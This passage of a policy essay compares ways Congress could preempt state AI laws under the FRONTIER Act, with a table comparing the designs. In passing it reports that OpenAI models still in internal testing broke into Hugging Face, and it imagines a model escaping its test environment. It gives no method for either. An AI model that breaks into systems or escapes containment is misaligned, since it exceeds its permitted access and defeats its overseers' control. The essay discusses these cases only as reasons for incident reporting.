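The freeze would also last longer than three years in practice. Under the June draft, states could not pass a development law during the freeze, even one that would take effect afterward. If the freeze ran from January 2027 to January 2030, a California law passed after it ended would ordinarily take effect in January 2031. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029 are a bigger loss than the existing ones, because growing risks will make stronger laws politically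 possible. Congress could shorten the gap by letting states pass laws that take effect when the freeze ends. It would then also have concrete alternatives to consider when deciding whether to renew the freeze.

### A waiver for one state

The FRONTIER Act has no waiver provision. If Congress added one modeled on the car-emissions law, California could keep a stricter AI rule, other states could copy it exactly, and companies would face at most two standards. This would be worthwhile for reporting and auditing, because comparing two rules yields most of what could be learned from comparing four. It would achieve much less for rules on training, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country will follow the stricter rule everywhere, leaving no model trained under the looser rule for comparison.

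The car waiver test, which depends on unusual local conditions, would not suit AI. If the purpose is learning, the test should be whether the state has the staff to run a trial and will publish the results. The choice of state also matters, because a waiver for California lets its legislature influence the whole country, while a company might respond to a small state's rule by switching off the product there, as Nest did with facial recognition in Illinois.

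Early warning would survive mainly in the states that used the waiver, and other states would benefit only if officials shared what they learned. The federal government can also take a waiver back, as California found in 2025. A guaranteed term of, say, five years would protect a state from a hostile agency but not from a later Congress.

### Development for Congress, use for the states

Fu and Phillips-Robins call a division between development and deployment "one natural place to start". They draw on the economic principle that the most local government that can manage an issue, and that bears the full effects of its decisions, should handle it. States know their housing and insurance markets, but a state's rule on training affects customers everywhere.

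This division keeps policy experimentation where it is most informative, as with hiring software, and ends it for catastrophic risk, where comparing states reveals little about outcomes. It also gives companies a single rule for the product that is hardest for them to vary. It is probably the best of the designs on both counts.

A strict division does badly on early warning. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Under such a division, a state could not have passed a law requiring OpenAI to report the break-in, and residents could not have complained about a model they had never used. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reports that opponents of the June draft argued that state lawmakers see the effects on their constituents sooner than federal lawmakers do. That is plausible for chatbots and hiring tools, but not for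 dangers that arise before release, which a state has no local way to detect unless developers must report them.

The other weak point is the boundary of what counts as regulating development. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, so a law would count if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train. On that reading, the June draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps Idaho's chatbot law. Route Fifty reported that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states similarly predicted, in a letter to Congress, that the technology industry would use the clause in court against laws the clause's sponsors never meant it to reach.

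Bullock's reading is uncertain, because no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". Congress could instead borrow "expressly regulates" from the CAN-SPAM Act. Bullock understands that phrase to cover only laws that name the forbidden subject. States would keep more of their laws, but they could also regulate training as long as their laws didn't mention it.

### One rule with many enforcers

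Another design sets a ceiling and lets state attorneys general enforce it. It offers companies the most uniformity but allows almost no policy experimentation, since states can differ only in how hard they enforce it.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives could improve on the early warning that states have now. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law did not cover. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

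The states' own role is less secure. Attorneys general would opt in to receive reports under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write, with no deadline for doing so. Only attorneys general who have opted in may sue, so if the department wrote no regulations, a developer could argue that none had validly opted in and none could sue. Congress could fix this by requiring that reports go to every attorney general who asks, with or without regulations.

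Even then, state officials would receive only the kinds of report that Congress had thought to require.

### Letting states keep collecting reports

Congress could bar state safety rules and still let states require reports. *Preemption of state requirements and exemptions to preemption*, from J. J. Keller Compliance Network, explains that the federal chemicals law lets states require information that federal law does not. An AI statute could copy that exception. Congress would set national safety and auditing duties, and states could require reports on whatever the federal rule left out, such as safeguards that failed without causing harm or incidents with models below the computing threshold. States could not demand a second copy of a report that federal officials already receive.

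As the earlier reporting example showed, the exception would cost companies little if only a few states used it. If all fifty did, the cost would grow, and small offices might receive more trivial reports than they could handle. Congress could limit both problems by requiring one form and one filing address while letting each state add to the kinds of events that must be reported.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A report on how a model escaped its test environment may describe a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed, and fifty offices are harder to secure than one. Congress could reasonably limit the most sensitive details to states that meet a federal security standard.

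The FRONTIER Act would bar new state reporting duties on developers but leave states some other sources of safety information. A state could open a portal for voluntary reports, or require a bank that uses AI but doesn't develop it to report when the AI harms customers. If a runaway model stole a retailer's customer records, the retailer would still have to notify customers under the state's general breach law. But the bill counts any organization that trains or owns a model as a developer, so a hospital that had trained its own could argue it was exempt from state reporting. Banks and retailers also know nothing about a model still in testing until it reaches them.

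Of the bill's three bans on state rules, the one on reporting therefore looks like the worst trade. Companies would save little, and the public would lose a source of warnings that a single federal definition cannot fully replace.

### A rule that the agency must review

As the worked example showed, a ceiling does much less harm if the government regularly revises it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review its requirements for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. But the bill doesn't require it to consider evidence from the states, and it could only raise the thresholds. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, the department could not extend the duties to their developers, even though such thresholds date back to a 2023 executive order, according to CSIS. Only Congress could change the definition of an incident, and the yearly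 reports it would get from the Government Accountability Office would cover only the market for licensed auditors.

A stronger version would require the department to publish the states' findings by a fixed date and explain what it would change in response. As it did for chemicals, Congress could also end the ceiling automatically if the department missed its deadline. It could also let a majority of states force the department to propose a rule, as Dodd-Frank does for consumer finance.

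A review depends on existing evidence, however. If a ceiling blocks every differing rule and every state report, officials can examine only how the national rule performed, with nothing to compare it to. This design therefore works only alongside one that allows some of those rules or reports.

### Trial first, then one rule

CSIS proposes letting state frameworks evolve and using the results in a national law. Suppose four states in the worked example test different rules for one year, and Congress then permanently adopts the best one, or no rule if all four fail. The country would gain 87.4 over the decade, almost as much as if the state trials continued, without a lasting patchwork of rules. If Congress instead picked one of the four before the results were in, the country could expect to gain only 30.

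According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the House sponsors' June draft took up the main distinguishing feature of Illinois's law, its independent audits, and greatly expanded it. Bullock doubts that Illinois's audit requirement would work well, because companies pay their own auditors and the state law gives no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. The sponsors tried to fix this with federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules. They may be right, but Illinois's requirement had not yet taken effect, so they were relying on a prediction of how it would work.

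CSIS's evidence has the same limit. CSIS calls the states test beds because the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. That shows what legislatures will pass, but not whether those laws prevent harm.

Politics may also require Congress to act early. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the best time for a national rule is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. That time can pass before the evidence is available, especially for a harm that builds as slowly as mortgage defaults did. Congress could pass a statute now with a ceiling on state rules that takes effect at a later date, and only for subjects on which the Government Accountability Office has published a comparison of state results. Companies would know when the patchwork of state laws was likely to end, and states would have a reason to compete to write the rule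 that replaced it. But Congress might drop the condition as the date approached.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Policy experimentation | Early warning | Uniformity for companies | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stricter rules only | Nearly all survives | A common minimum | A large state's stricter rule governs the country |
| Ceiling with a three-year sunset | None on the barred subjects until it ends | Federal reports, general laws and injury suits | High but temporary | Congress renews it without evidence |
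| Waiver for one state | Two rules at a time | Strong in states that use the waiver | Two standards at most | The federal government revokes the waiver |
| Federal rules on development, state rules on use | Full on use, none on development | Strong after release, federal only before it | High for training, low for uses | States miss dangers that arise before release |
| Ceiling that state attorneys general enforce | Almost none | Strong for events Congress has defined | Very high | The definition misses a harm, or the reports never reach the states |
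| Ceiling with state reporting preserved | Almost none, except in reporting rules | Nearly all survives | High, apart from extra filings | Trivial reports pile up, or sensitive ones leak |
| Ceiling with scheduled reviews | Whatever other clauses leave | Whatever other clauses leave | High | The agency misses its deadlines or ignores the evidence |
| Trial period, then one rule | Full at first, then none | Full at first, then depends on the final rule | Low at first, then high | Congress acts before the results, or never |

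Congress can combine these designs. For frontier models, a national set of safety duties with state reporting and a compulsory review would keep most of the early warning and uniformity. States could no longer experiment with those duties, but that loss matters least when the harm is too rare for states to compare results. For hiring software or chatbots, where states can learn more from trials, they could keep their own rules above a federal minimum.

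### What each proposal assumes about the federal rule

How well any ceiling works depends on the quality of the federal rule that comes with it. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress removes state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The federal government has far more capacity to write and enforce such rules. California, for instance, has no realistic way to make xAI expand its cursory safety framework. But Bullock admits that this assumes the Commerce Department will do a decent job, and notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock thinks a federal framework might still be worth having, because a later crisis could persuade officials to use it. That possibility is a good reason to pass a federal law, but it does little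 to justify barring state laws before officials are willing to use the federal one.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it takes a similar approach. Rep. Lori Trahan's office writes in a summary that the Act "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The bar on state rules matches the federal duties better in subject than in timing, since it would begin immediately but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Congress could close this gap by starting each part of the bar only when the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

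Some supporters of federal control would replace state rules with little more than voluntary guidance. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would have a Commerce Department center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, believes this would let agencies occupy the field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. Courts might well disagree, since field preemption usually rests on comprehensive binding rules. If courts agreed with Jung, companies could ignore the federal guidance and face no state AI law either.

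Jung also reports that Anthropic wants courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguities in the states' favor. Congress could write that instruction into any of the ceilings. Companies would have less certainty in borderline cases, but the instruction would limit the damage if the federal rule turned out to be narrower than its drafters thought.

The state lawmakers who wrote to Congress assume that the replacement will be inadequate. They say the June draft would override state laws on developing any model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This claim was largely right about smaller models but wrong about frontier models, for which the draft had detailed duties.

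People who want faster innovation also have reason to worry about the federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing useful technology far more than safety requires. In the Senate talks, according to Stan, Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If those experts were too few or too cautious, every developer in the country would have to wait for them.
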